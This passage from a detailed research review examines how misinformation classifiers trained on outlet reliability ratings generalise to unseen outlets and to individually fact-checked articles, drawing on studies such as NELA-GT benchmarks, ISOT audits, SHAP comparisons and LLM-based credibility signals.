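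This agreement between raters is evidence that the ratings reflect more than one editor's opinion. A researcher who swaps one rater for another will usually get a similar ranking of outlets. But raters can agree about outlets no matter how many individual articles are mislabeled. In the two-outlet example, a hundred raters could all rank the first outlet above the second, and the 700 true articles at the second outlet would still have the wrong label. The raters also look at many of the same things, so they can agree for reasons that have little to do with a particular story.

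People also agree more easily about an outlet than about an article. An outlet's rating is based on years of publishing, so misjudging a few stories makes little difference. The fact-checkers in the NYU panel had one article and a day to decide, so their level of agreement, a kappa of 0.42, is roughly what one might expect.

Raters whose scores correlate highly can still disagree widely once researchers turn those scores into a list of bad sites. *Higher Ground?* (Bozarth, Saraf and Budak, 2020) compared several published lists using tweets about the 2016 US presidential nominees, and estimated that between 2% and 40% of the news was fake, depending on the list. Two raters can rank every outlet in the same order and still produce very different estimates if one sets a lower cut-off, or if a single heavily shared site appears on only one list.

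The NYU study lists the Independent Journal Review (IJR), a conservative-leaning news site, in two categories. IJR is among the mainstream conservative outlets because it has a large readership, and among the low-quality outlets with no clear leaning because it was on the earlier research list. An IJR article could have entered the sample under either category.

### What outlet ratings are good for

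Outlet ratings still work well for questions about many articles at once. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one group of people sees more unreliable news than another. Each person comes across hundreds of links, too many to check. If about 38% of articles from low-quality outlets are false or misleading, compared with 2% or 3% elsewhere, a person who sees many more links to low-quality outlets will almost certainly see more falsehoods. The researcher can therefore compare the groups without knowing which links were false.

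Aslett and colleagues used both outlet ratings and a panel of hired fact-checkers in the same study. In one experiment, they asked people to search Google before judging a news story, and recorded the top ten results through a browser extension. The fact-checkers rated the stories, while the team used NewsGuard's scores and cut-off to identify unreliable sites in the search results. Searches about false or misleading stories returned at least one unreliable site 38% of the time, compared with 15% for true stories. When people pasted in a false story's headline or web address, the search returned at least one unreliable site 77% of the time.

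People who searched were more likely to believe the false stories than people who didn't. The increase was clear among those who got at least 10% of their results from unreliable sites, and absent among those who saw only sites with scores above 85. Some pages on the "unreliable" sites were no doubt accurate, which would have made the comparison less precise. Researchers can still find a pattern across hundreds of searches when many pages don't match their site's rating, but they can't rely on that rating to judge a single page.

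Fact-checkers can also use ratings to decide which stories to check first, while still judging each story themselves. At the rates in the NYU sample, a checker who picked popular stories from low-quality outlets would find a false or misleading one in every two or three. At mainstream outlets, finding one would take between 31 and 62 stories.

Exposure measures count nothing that reputable outlets publish, so they miss false or misleading stories there, which can add up even at low rates. With the shares above, if people read mainstream stories 12 to 24 times as often as low-quality ones, about half of all such stories they read would come from mainstream outlets. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only one or two articles, but it shows how counting only visits to bad sites can understate the problem.

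Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) found something similar for vaccines in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*. They combined survey experiments with data on what American users saw to estimate how much 13,206 links had changed people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered that intention more per view. But few people saw them, and the total effect of unflagged vaccine-skeptical links was 46 times as large. Many of those links came from mainstream outlets. One Chicago Tribune story, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, drew roughly six times as many views as all the flagged misinformation combined. Its facts were accurate, but many readers probably took it as evidence that the vaccine was dangerous.

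People can also share accurate reporting to support misleading claims. *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news for promoting potentially misleading narratives* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2025) examines articles from reliable outlets that Twitter users shared alongside fake news. These articles were more likely than others from the same outlets to contain narratives found in misinformation. Neither outlet labels nor article labels would identify this kind of misinformation, because the article is true and only the claim people use it to support is misleading.

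## Tests on outlets the classifier has not seen

A platform that wants to block articles from badly rated outlets can keep a list of those outlets. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a classifier becomes useful when an outlet has no rating yet. Random splits don't test this case.

### How far the scores fall

Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned each outlet in NELA-GT-2018, with all its articles, to either training or testing. They ran the experiment with five different divisions, again keeping the two classes equal in size. When RoBERTa received both headline and text, its accuracy fell from 96.9% on the random split to an average of 80.4% on unseen outlets.

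Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers (2022), in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, made the same comparison on NELA-GT-2019. They left out outlets rated "mixed" and trained two classifiers on 10,000 articles: DistilBERT, a small language model, and logistic regression, an older method that adds up the weights of words and short phrases.

| Classifier | Random split | Unseen outlets | Drop in points |
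|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: logistic regression, headlines | 77.5% | 67.2% | 10.3 |
| Zhou and colleagues: RoBERTa, headlines | 85.2% | 70.4% | 14.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues: RoBERTa, headlines and text | 96.9% | 80.4% | 16.6 |
| Bašić and colleagues: logistic regression, headlines and text | 83.8% | 74.5% | 9.3 |
| Bašić and colleagues: DistilBERT, headlines and text | 91.3% | 75.4% | 15.9 |

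In both studies, the language models' scores fell further on unseen outlets than logistic regression's. DistilBERT beat logistic regression by almost eight points on the random split but by less than one point on unseen outlets. Most of its advantage apparently came from learning more about the outlets in the training set.

The results also varied widely around the 80.4% average. The standard deviation across the five divisions was 11.9 points, with the best result above 90% and the worst below 60%. A study that reports only one division could therefore make the same classifier look excellent or nearly useless.

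RoBERTa did better on some subjects than others. Sports words were common in the headlines of articles it classified correctly, while its errors were mostly in political news, where detecting misinformation matters more.

Zhou and colleagues also rated whole outlets by taking a vote among the predictions for each outlet's articles. This gave the right label for 85.1% of unseen outlets, compared with 69.3% for always choosing the more common label. RoBERTa did no worse with headlines alone (87.8%). Results were poorer for outlets with fewer than 100 articles, which is a problem because a new site won't have published much. Even some outlets with over 1,000 articles got the wrong label.

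### Why some new outlets are easier than others

A new outlet may be easy to classify because it resembles one from the training set. To test this, Zhou and colleagues calculated a similarity score for each unseen outlet:

similarity = (distance to the nearest training outlet with the opposite label) / (distance to the nearest training outlet with the same label).

A high score means that the closest outlet in the training set has the same label. The team used four distance measures to compare the ten outlets that RoBERTa classified most accurately with the ten it classified least accurately. The first group's average score was 1.9 to 2.5 times the second group's, depending on the distance measure.

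This evidence is weaker than it looks because the method builds in some association between accuracy and similarity. The distances are between RoBERTa's internal summaries of articles, which the model also uses to make its predictions. When RoBERTa classifies an article correctly, for whatever reason, its summary of that article will tend to be close to its summaries of training articles with the same label.

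Verhoeven and colleagues provide better evidence, because they removed whole groups of outlets from training. Their benchmark, misinfo-general, contains 4.2 million articles from the 488 outlets in their cleaned NELA data. It tests detectors on six kinds of difference between new articles and the training articles: publication date, event covered, topic, outlet, the outlet's political leaning, and the type of misinformation the outlet publishes.

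| Articles kept out of training | MCC on familiar kinds of article | MCC on the held-out kind |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets chosen at random | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check lists as "Questionable" | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The starting scores differ because each comparison has its own training and test articles. Holding out outlets at random lowered scores the least, probably because it leaves similar outlets in the training set, such as other conspiracy sites. Removing every "Questionable" outlet leaves only conspiracy, pseudoscience and satire sites as examples of unreliable news, and training on these prepares a classifier poorly to recognize partisan sites with a record of failed fact checks.

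False stories themselves may differ between these families. A vaccine hoax and a smear against a politician may share little wording, so a classifier could learn real signs of one kind of falsehood and still miss the other. The results can't rule this out, but they show that what the classifiers learned was specific to certain kinds of outlet, and that a detector trained mostly on one side of politics shouldn't be trusted on the other.

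### New events matter much less

Although classifiers do badly on new outlets, Verhoeven and colleagues found no loss in performance on articles about a new event, COVID-19.

Zhou and colleagues were concerned that a model might memorise the label of one article about an event and apply it to other articles about the same event. In two days of October 2018, for example, more than 60 outlets in their dataset published over 100 articles about the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. They trained RoBERTa on 2018 articles and tested it on each month of 2019. Its accuracy showed no clear trend as the gap widened. They still recommend splitting training and test articles by date, since a stronger model might memorise events and a year is a short gap.

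*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) found a similar result on a third dataset, ISOT, a popular collection of 21,417 Reuters articles labelled real and 23,481 articles labelled fake because they came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The audit used average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones and, like AUROC, doesn't depend on a cut-off. The best simple word-counting classifier scored 0.9995 on a random split and 0.9964 when trained on earlier articles and tested on later ones.

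Performance fell further when the test articles covered different subjects from the training articles. Verma trained the classifier on the sections of ISOT about American politics and general news, then tested it on sections such as world news and the Middle East. Average precision fell to 0.9475. DistilBERT lost 12.9 points on the same test, despite an F1 of 0.9995 on validation articles from the training subjects.

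The likely reason for the difference is that a pandemic changes what a site writes about but not its editors, templates, stock phrases or rating. Splitting by date is often recommended as a more realistic test, but in these datasets it still allows the main shortcut, which is recognizing the outlet.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Zhou and colleagues took RoBERTa's score of 95.0% with shuffled ratings as evidence that models just memorise which outlets have which label. Both this result and the MCC of 0.18 that Verhoeven and colleagues reported for identifying outlets from cleaned text can be right, although they seem to conflict.

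With shuffled labels, RoBERTa could score well only by recognising outlets, so the experiment shows that it can memorise them, but not how much it does so with real labels. If RoBERTa had learned only a list of outlets from the real labels, it would have scored about 50% on outlets not on the list. It scored 80.4%, so the claim that it was just memorising is overstated.

An MCC of 0.18 is also a stronger result than it may seem, because there are 488 possible outlets. If all the outlets were the same size, it would mean naming the right one about 18% of the time, roughly 90 times as often as by guessing. Predicting reliability requires much less precision. Suppose a model can narrow each article down to the true outlet and four similar ones, three of which share its label. Picking one of the five at random gives the right outlet 20% of the time and the right label 80% of the time.

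The two teams also trained their models differently. Verhoeven and colleagues kept most of the language model's internal weights fixed, so it relied largely on features it had learned before seeing these articles. Zhou and colleagues let training adjust RoBERTa over ten passes through the training articles, which gave it far more opportunity to pick up small habits of particular outlets. The larger drops for language models in the first table fit this explanation, as does Verma's finding that DistilBERT lost more than a simple classifier when the subject changed. A fully trained model would probably score above 0.18 at identifying outlets from the cleaned text, though only training the same model both ways would show by how much.

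Accuracy can be converted to MCC to compare the two results. When the classes are equal in size and the errors fall evenly on both, MCC is twice the accuracy minus one. On that assumption, RoBERTa's fall from 96.9% to 80.4% accuracy is a fall in MCC from about 0.94 to 0.61, or roughly a third. The classifier in the benchmark fell from 0.48 to 0.37, a little under a quarter. The model that was less able to recognise outlets scored lower on familiar ones, and its score dropped less on new ones. The comparison is rough, partly because the benchmark includes outlets with mixed records, which are harder to place in either class.

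### Outlet names and house style

Masking names is the other obvious difference between the two experiments. Bašić and colleagues show why someone would want to do it. They ranked the 30,000 words and phrases in their logistic regression by weight, and several of the highest were names of outlets or agencies:

- "tass", the Russian state news agency, was 3rd
- "ap", for the Associated Press, was 7th
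- "natural news" was 9th
- "cnsnews" was 23rd
- "breitbart" was 30th.

The two features above "tass" were "apos" and "read more". The first looks like leftover web page code for an apostrophe, and the second is a common link on news pages. Neither bears on whether a story is true. "cnn" and "msnbc" were also in the top 50. They may reflect an outlet's subject matter as much as its identity, since partisan sites often attack other news organisations. Masking an outlet's references to itself would leave its mentions of other organisations in place.

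Verma measured the effect of such cleaning on ISOT. The name Reuters appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and a fifth of the articles in a random test set also appeared word for word in the training set. Removing the name, the datelines and the duplicates lowered a logistic regression's F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981. F1 was still 0.926 after the 1,000 most heavily weighted words were also deleted.

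The remaining evidence was spread across ordinary habits of writing and publishing. "Said" and the names of weekdays pointed towards Reuters, while "video", "featured image" and "getty images" pointed towards the other outlets. A classifier trained on only 543 labelled articles reached an F1 of 0.933. ISOT is an extreme case because all its real articles come from one agency, so masking names may matter more in a collection with hundreds of outlets. But masking names seems unlikely to account for most of the gap between the two experiments.

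### A tool that can hide the problem

With logistic regression, a researcher can read the weight of each word and notice the outlet names. Language models have no list of word weights, so researchers often use SHAP, a method based on game theory that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. Bašić and colleagues tested SHAP on their logistic regression, where they already knew the weights.

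Bašić and colleagues list nine of the top 50 features by weight as outlet names. Only one of these, "tass", was also in the top 50 by SHAP, where it ranked 30th. The two lists of 50 overlapped by less than 40%. Of the 32 features that were in the top 50 only by SHAP, 20 were function words or combinations of them, including "the", which ranked 6,557th by weight. Bašić and colleagues concluded that SHAP may be unsuitable for text.

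That conclusion is probably too broad, because the two rankings measure different things. In the standard version of SHAP for a linear classifier, a word's contribution to one prediction is

w × (x − average x),

where w is the word's weight and x measures how prominent the word is in that article. To rank words overall, Bašić and colleagues ignored the sign and averaged the contributions over every article. An outlet's name may decide the prediction in the few articles that contain it and contribute almost nothing elsewhere, so its average is small. "The" has a tiny weight but appears nearly everywhere.

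The formula may also explain another result that they considered impossible, in which the same word was the top evidence for "reliable" in one article and for "unreliable" in another. When a word is absent, the value in the brackets is negative, so its absence counts as evidence against the label that its presence supports.

Someone who checks a detector by its average SHAP ranking could still miss that it relies on outlet names. Bašić and colleagues also inspected several dozen explanations of DistilBERT's predictions. In one article about a figure skating championship, SHAP marked "skating" as evidence of unreliability in the headline and of reliability in the first sentence.

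### Training on more outlets

If classifiers learn the habits of the outlets they train on, one remedy is to train on a wider range of outlets. Verhoeven and colleagues found that this helped their classifiers generalise. Adding more articles doesn't have the same effect. In preliminary experiments, Bašić and colleagues increased the size of their dataset tenfold and saw no significant change in performance.

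A model trained on only three unreliable outlets can learn each one's habits separately. If the training set has three hundred, features that many of them share become more useful than the quirks of any one, and these shared features should also apply to more of the outlets that appear later.

However, the features that diverse outlets share may not relate to truth. If most unreliable sites use emotional headlines and most reliable ones use agency style, a classifier trained on more of both will learn that difference more thoroughly. The choice of outlets also matters, since the fall from 0.56 to 0.19 suggests that adding many more left-leaning sites would do little for a classifier that has to judge right-leaning ones.

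### Training a model to forget the outlet

A more direct remedy is to penalise the model for recognising outlets. *Adversarial* training does this with two classifiers that share one language model. One predicts the label and the other predicts the outlet. The shared part learns to help the first and hinder the second, by minimising

(error in predicting the label) − λ × (error in predicting the outlet),

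where λ sets how much recognising the outlet costs. Meanwhile, the outlet classifier keeps trying to find any clues that remain.

*We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020) applied this to predicting whether news articles lean left, centre or right, and tested it on articles from unseen outlets. Adversarial training helped. A second method, triplet loss, gave sizeable improvements over standard language models. It trains the model to place one article closer to a second than to a third. To discourage the model from using the outlet, the second article should have the same label as the first but come from a different outlet, and the third should come from the same outlet as the first but have a different label.

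These methods are much less suited to outlet labels. When every article from an outlet has the same label, there is no third article to choose. Adversarial training also has a logical limit. Let Z be the model's internal summary of an article, with S for the outlet and r(S) for its label as before. Because the label depends only on the outlet, a Z with no information about S would also have none about r(S), and the model could only guess at the label.

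With outlet labels, adversarial training can at most remove the differences between outlets with the same rating. The classifier could lose the ability to tell one conspiracy site from another but still recognise conspiracy sites in general. That might help with new outlets, but it wouldn't separate true articles from false ones at the same outlet. Article labels don't have this limit, because they vary within an outlet and a classifier may still be able to predict them after training removes information about the outlet's identity.

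In a related approach, Zhou and colleagues trained a model directly on the distances between outlets to help it generalise better, but their preliminary results showed no significant improvement. Verma lists adversarial removal of outlet signals from ISOT as future work.

*Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, a 2026 study of five news datasets, uses a method with a confusingly similar name, virtual adversarial training. It finds the small changes to the input that would most alter the model's prediction, then trains the model to give the same answer despite them. The procedure does not target the outlet. It is useful because a model can learn from articles without using their labels, so the study could compare it with the usual practice of labeling each article with its outlet's rating.

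### Models that already know the outlets

Verhoeven and colleagues also compared their trained classifier with a reasoning model, a large language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The reasoning model scored an MCC of 0.52, and the classifier scored 0.41. Wider knowledge may help the reasoning model judge the claims in articles, but Verhoeven and colleagues caution that the model may already contain information about the outlets.

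Large language models are trained on huge amounts of web text, which can include the articles in a test set, discussions of the outlets that published them, and the outlets' ratings. Keeping an outlet out of the researchers' own training set doesn't remove anything the model learned about it earlier.

*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) gives some support to this concern. It showed vision-language models, which process both images and text, the same neutral news articles under the branding of eight outlets. The models had different built-in estimates of each outlet's credibility, with Reuters, The Guardian and the BBC near the top. The experiment displayed the branding, but the benchmark masked outlets' references to themselves, so prior knowledge would have helped the reasoning model only if it recognised the article or worked out the outlet from other clues. It may have done so, but that may not explain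 all of its lead.

### What success on a new outlet means

Holding out some outlets for testing doesn't stop a model from memorising every outlet in its training set, though some developers treat it as a cure for shortcuts. *TRACE* (2025), a system that scores the reliability of web content, trains on 80% of its outlets and keeps the rest for validation and testing. Its developers state that this "ensures the model learns content-level features rather than source-specific priors", but the split can't ensure that, because it only changes which articles count in the test.

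Tests on new outlets still measure how well a detector predicts outlet ratings rather than whether it can judge the truth of an article. The New York University sample allows a rough estimate of how often the two agree. With equal numbers of articles from low-quality and mainstream outlets, and the rates of false articles found in that sample, a perfect fact-checker would match the outlet labels for about 68% of articles. A more generous count, which treats every undecided article as false, raises this to 76%.

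RoBERTa averaged 80.4% on unseen outlets. If the proportions in NELA were similar to those in the New York sample, some of that accuracy must have come from something other than truth. The two datasets cover different outlets and years, and RoBERTa's results varied widely between divisions, so the margin over the 76% limit isn't decisive. The benchmark's MCC of 0.37 is below the equivalent limit, about 0.43 on the less generous count. But to reach 0.37 through truth alone, a classifier would have to check facts almost perfectly using only the wording of each article.

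## Tests on individually checked articles and other datasets

Training a classifier on outlet labels and then testing it on individually checked articles shows what it has learned more directly than testing it on unseen outlets, where the articles are still labelled by outlet. Torabi Asr and Taboada ran the more direct test in 2018 with the collection that Rashkin and colleagues had labelled by outlet. Few others have been able to, since almost all large-scale work on misinformation in news articles relies on outlet labels, as Park and colleagues point out.

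### An outlet-trained classifier on checked articles

Torabi Asr and Taboada tried several neural networks and older methods. A support vector machine, which separates the classes by the widest possible margin, performed best, with an F1 of 0.96 on development data and 0.75 on a test set from outlets absent from the training data. Rashkin and colleagues had reported 0.91 and 0.65, so the classifier was good by the standards of the time.

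They then ran it on three sets of articles with individual verdicts:

- 360 articles, half satirical and half legitimate, which Rubin and colleagues had matched by topic
- 1,380 articles about the 2016 US election, posted by nine left-wing, right-wing and mainstream Facebook pages and rated by BuzzFeed
- 145 articles that spread claims checked by Snopes, a site that investigates rumours.

The classifier could only answer "trusted", "satire", "hoax" or "propaganda", so the test was whether true and false articles received different mixes of answers.

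The classifier's labels mostly didn't track the accuracy of the BuzzFeed articles. BuzzFeed had rated 1,090 of them mostly true, 170 a mixture of true and false, and 64 mostly false, and had found no factual content in the other 56. The classifier's most common label in all four groups was "hoax". It labeled a somewhat larger share of the mostly true articles "trusted" than of the mostly false ones, but the difference was negligible. It may have learned little more than to associate chatty writing about American politics with American News, the source of all its hoax examples.

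The result was better on the Snopes articles, where the answers "hoax" and "propaganda" were strongly associated with the verdicts "false" and "mostly false". Torabi Asr and Taboada found this encouraging because it suggests that many false articles share topics or language with disreputable outlets. They attribute the difference between the BuzzFeed and Snopes results to topic. The BuzzFeed articles all concern one election, while the Snopes articles cover many subjects, some of which are more prone to falsehood than others. The satire set supports this explanation, since its satirical and legitimate articles were matched by topic and the classifier gave both groups fairly similar mixes of answers.

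A chi-square test, which checks whether two sets of categories are related, found a significant association between answers and true labels in all four test sets (p < 0.001). This result reveals little about the strength of the association, which Cramér's V measures on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test compared all four answers with all the veracity categories, a V of 0.08 would be significant at that level for the 1,380 BuzzFeed articles, while the 145 Snopes articles would need a V of about 0.28. The Snopes association would then have been at least moderate, but the BuzzFeed one could have been almost useless in practice.

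Even the Snopes result doesn't show that the classifier could judge individual articles. Most of the false articles on Snopes probably come from disreputable sites, so the classifier could beat chance by recognising outlets, as in the two-outlet example. Labelling each article separately removes the error in the test labels, but to rule out outlet recognition, the test must also compare true and false articles from the same outlet.

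Collecting the Snopes set also showed how easily articles can be mislabeled. Torabi Asr and Taboada used software to follow every link on Snopes's fact-checking pages and gathered about 4,000 articles, each paired with a claim and its verdict. They checked 312 of the pairs by hand and found that only 145 of the articles spread the claim. Another 125 gave background, 38 were irrelevant or garbled, three were ambiguous and one debunked the claim. Without this check, the verdict would have been attached to the wrong article in more than half of these pairs. Two annotators disagreed on 146 of the 312, and a third decided those cases.

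### Evidence that outlet labels transfer

*Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, a 2026 study by Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi, reports much better results for outlet labels. They trained BERT, the language model on which RoBERTa and DistilBERT are based, on one dataset at a time and tested it on others. The outlet labels came from NELA-GT-2019. The other datasets were ISOT, FakeNewsNet (built from the verdicts of two fact-checking sites) and a set from a 2018 competition on the data science website Kaggle.

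The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for fake articles and the F1 for real ones.

| Training data | Tested on Kaggle | Tested on FakeNewsNet | Tested on ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 0.631 | 0.437 | 0.816 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.462 | 0.768 | 0.482 |
| ISOT | 0.354 | 0.224 | 0.999 |
| NELA-GT-2019 (outlet labels) | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.961 |

The classifier trained on ISOT was nearly perfect on ISOT but did poorly on the other datasets, where its scores almost exactly match those of a program that gives every article the same label. Such a program with accuracy A has an F1 of 2A/(1 + A) for the class it always predicts and 0 for the other, so its macro-F1 is A/(1 + A). On Kaggle, the classifier's accuracy was 0.548, for which the formula gives a macro-F1 of 0.354, the same as its actual score. On FakeNewsNet, its accuracy was 0.285, for which the formula gives 0.222, and it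 scored 0.224. Most FakeNewsNet articles are real, so the classifier must have labeled nearly all of them fake. It had apparently learned to treat any article that didn't read like Reuters as fake.

Training on outlet labels, by contrast, gave the best transfer to all three datasets. On Kaggle, the classifier trained on NELA even beat the one trained on Kaggle's own articles.

Kishi and colleagues also added the NELA articles and their outlet labels to each of the smaller training sets. Across the six pairings of different training and test datasets, macro-F1 rose by 27 points on average. The largest gain, from 0.482 to 0.940, was for training on FakeNewsNet and testing on ISOT. Scores on the dataset used for training fell by less than a point.

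When Kishi and colleagues used the same NELA articles without their labels, through virtual adversarial training, scores on the other datasets fell by about 1.4 points on average. The outlet labels therefore contributed to the gain, which more text alone doesn't explain. In five of the six pairings, models trained on NELA alone scored higher than models trained on NELA and the smaller dataset together, so the smaller datasets' labels added little or hurt performance.

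NELA also has a larger training set, with about 408,000 articles, while the others have between 15,000 and 40,000. It covers many outlets in both classes, so a classifier can't separate them by recognising Reuters. Verhoeven and colleagues found that a wider range of outlets helped classifiers generalise, so variety is a more likely explanation than size. The comparison is fair evidence that outlet labels from hundreds of sites are more useful than labels from a narrow dataset. Whether it's also evidence about veracity depends on how the test datasets were labelled.

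### How ISOT and Kaggle got their labels

Kishi and colleagues describe ISOT, Kaggle and FakeNewsNet as having article-level labels. This is misleading for ISOT, whose fake articles were labelled according to the websites they came from. In *Fake News Dataset*, a repost whose description matches ISOT, Rajput (2024) reports that PolitiFact and Wikipedia flagged those websites. Cultural Cartography's *corpus isot fake news* names the same two, but states that "veracity was determined" using them. A reader could easily take this to mean that PolitiFact checked each of the 44,000 articles, when it only helped identify the websites.

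The NELA classifier that scored 0.961 on ISOT was therefore trained on one set of outlet labels and tested on another. Verma found that ISOT's subject headings clearly reflect where the labels come from. Real articles appear under "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake ones under six other headings, such as "left-news". A classifier given only the heading scored an F1 of 1.000.

Verma also tested ISOT-trained classifiers on 1,267 short statements from LIAR, which PolitiFact had checked individually. Two simple word-counting classifiers had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56, and DistilBERT had 0.57. All three were less accurate than a program that always answered "real" (56.35%). Part of the drop in performance probably comes from the change in format. LIAR statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for ISOT articles, so they have little room for house style or for details that might reveal that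 a story is false. Verma makes the same point and suggests repeating the test on full articles.

The origin of the Kaggle labels is less clear. A project page on GitHub, *fake news*, reproduces the competition's definition, in which a label of 1 marks an article as "potentially unreliable". Outlet ratings use the same vocabulary, but the definition doesn't establish who assigned the labels or what they looked at. According to the page, the competition's test file has no labels, yet Kishi and colleagues report labels for all 5,193 test articles without explaining where they came from.

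Oddly, the classifier trained on Kaggle scored only 0.631 on Kaggle's own test articles but 0.816 on ISOT. Kishi and colleagues think the official split gives a more realistic score because fewer near-copies of training articles end up in the test set. Another possible explanation is that some of the test labels are wrong, which would lower the score of even a perfect classifier. Either way, a score of 0.671 on Kaggle can't show that outlet labels teach a classifier to recognise falsehood.

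The NELA classifier's result on the next edition of NELA is also evidence against a general skill. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.787 on NELA-GT-2019 to 0.613 on NELA-GT-2020, although both editions follow the same labelling policy. The 2020 edition has about twice as many outlets, so many of its articles presumably came from outlets absent from the classifier's training data, and the proportion of unreliable articles was also much higher. The classifier did much better on ISOT than on NELA-GT-2020, so its ISOT result mainly shows that ISOT is easy.

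### The harder test

FakeNewsNet is a better test because its labels come from verdicts on individual stories. Most are celebrity stories that the site GossipCop rated, and the rest are political stories that PolitiFact checked. NELA is mainly political, so most of the subject matter is also unfamiliar to a detector trained on it.

On FakeNewsNet, the NELA classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.600 and an accuracy of 0.637. Three quarters of the dataset's articles are real, so a program that always answered "real" would be more accurate, at about 0.75. Its macro-F1 would be only 0.43, because it would never identify a fake article. The classifier's higher macro-F1 shows that it had learned something that applied to celebrity news.

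Estimates from the two published scores suggest that the classifier caught roughly 60% to 67% of the fake articles and wrongly flagged 35% to 38% of the real ones, depending on how many fakes were in the test set. About three in five of its "fake" verdicts were wrong. Its MCC was about 0.25, compared with 0.37 for predicting the ratings of unseen outlets in the benchmark by Verhoeven and colleagues. Detectors therefore seem to transfer less well to individually checked stories than to unseen outlets, though the two tests use different articles and models.

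Some of that 0.25 may also come from recognising kinds of outlet. *Fake News Theories* (2026) trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, on features suggested by theories of misinformation. On GossipCop, outlet credibility accounted for 97.2% of the importance that the trees assigned to all the features. This figure measures its importance relative to the other features, not the share of labels it predicted. The outlet can therefore remain by far the most useful clue to the verdicts even when they apply to stories. A classifier that can tell a gossip site's style from a newspaper's could then beat chance without judging any story.

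Kishi and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model, to classify the articles without training it on the task. It scored 0.604 on FakeNewsNet and 0.667 on Kaggle, almost the same as the classifier trained on more than 400,000 articles labelled by outlet. On ISOT it scored 0.851, well below the classifier's 0.961. The trained classifier had a clear advantage only on ISOT, where the labels are known to follow outlets.

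### Proxy targets

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Xiao and Mayer (2023) looked for this kind of mismatch across the field. They reviewed 248 well-cited papers on misinformation detection from 2009 to 2024 and examined the methods of 87 in detail. Two people independently coded a random sample of 30 papers and agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa above 0.80. Among the papers that report a score, about 70% report an accuracy above 80% on at least one task.

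Xiao and Mayer use the term *proxy target* for a signal that correlates with misinformation but can't by itself establish whether a text is true, such as emotional language, an author's reputation or the way a post spreads. A proxy can be useful for sorting many articles. It becomes a problem when a paper presents performance at detecting the proxy as performance at detecting misinformation, or when people who write misinformation learn to avoid the proxy.

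Every method in the survey for classifying whole articles relied on proxies, and the usual tests were unlikely to reveal this. About 42% of the article-level papers chose one or more narratives, such as a particular election, and used texts about them for both training and testing. About 60% compared their method with others but did not try it on a new dataset. Only one tested whether writers could evade detection by changing their style, and its detector's accuracy fell from above 80% to about 50%.

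Xiao and Mayer then rebuilt a neural network that Nasir and colleagues had published in 2021. They chose it because it was the most cited article-level method for which they could get both data and code. They reproduced the published result on ISOT with 99.5% accuracy, which fell to 98.7% after they scrubbed the text. On FA-KES, a set of 804 articles about the Syrian war, accuracy was 52.1%, slightly below the roughly 53% that calling every article true would have scored.

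A new test used excerpts from 100 Reuters articles and 100 New York Times articles published in 2023, all presumed true. The classifier accepted 72.7% of the Reuters excerpts and 67.3% of the Times excerpts, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap might have been larger, since all the real articles in ISOT come from Reuters, but with 100 articles from each outlet, even a 12-point gap could fail to reach significance. The fall from near-perfect accuracy on ISOT to 72.7% on new Reuters articles is more informative. The network had learned something narrower than Reuters's general style, which may have been closer to how Reuters covered politics in 2016 and 2017.

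Xiao and Mayer next made half of the excerpts from each outlet false by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics, while keeping the tone and style. The classifier's accuracy was 50.7% for Reuters and 49.2% for the Times. They also report the rates of each type of error, and conclude that house style strongly affected the verdicts. But those rates are hard to reconcile with the other results. They imply that the classifier rejected every true excerpt in the edited Reuters set, yet it had accepted nearly three quarters of the unedited Reuters excerpts.

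If a classifier accepts the same share p of articles whether or not someone has altered the facts, it is right about p of the true half and 1 − p of the false half, so its accuracy is always 50%. The results of 50.7% and 49.2% are therefore what one would expect from a classifier that doesn't respond to the edits. The test is demanding because wording alone can't show which version is correct, as with the council's library vote. But an outright fabrication can also differ from an accurate report only in its facts, and the 99.5% score on ISOT didn't reveal this weakness.

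The survey concludes that fully automated detection has limited value against human-written misinformation. Xiao and Mayer mostly excluded systems built on large language models because they could not examine the code, so this conclusion may not apply to those systems.

### Asking about signs of credibility

A large language model can look for signs of poor journalism without training on outlet labels or article labels. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals*, built a system called PASTEL that works this way, using a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters:

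1. The model reads an article and answers 19 separate questions, such as whether it cites experts, has a misleading headline or uses insults. It can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure".
2. A statistical method compares the answers across many articles and estimates how much weight each question deserves. It uses only the pattern of agreement among the answers, and discounts questions that largely repeat one another.
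3. The weighted answers produce a verdict of misinformation or not.

Leite and colleagues tested PASTEL on the two parts of FakeNewsNet and on two smaller sets, Celebrity and FakeNewsAMT. Celebrity contains 500 web articles checked against gossip-checking sites. FakeNewsAMT contains 240 real news articles and 240 false versions written by paid crowd workers.

RoBERTa's average macro-F1 fell from 0.89 when the training and test articles came from the same dataset to 0.46 when they came from different ones, while PASTEL's fell from 0.78 to 0.75. RoBERTa did much worse when the subject changed. It scored 0.74 on Celebrity after training on GossipCop. After training on PolitiFact's political stories, it scored 0.25 on GossipCop, where calling every article misinformation would have scored 0.18.

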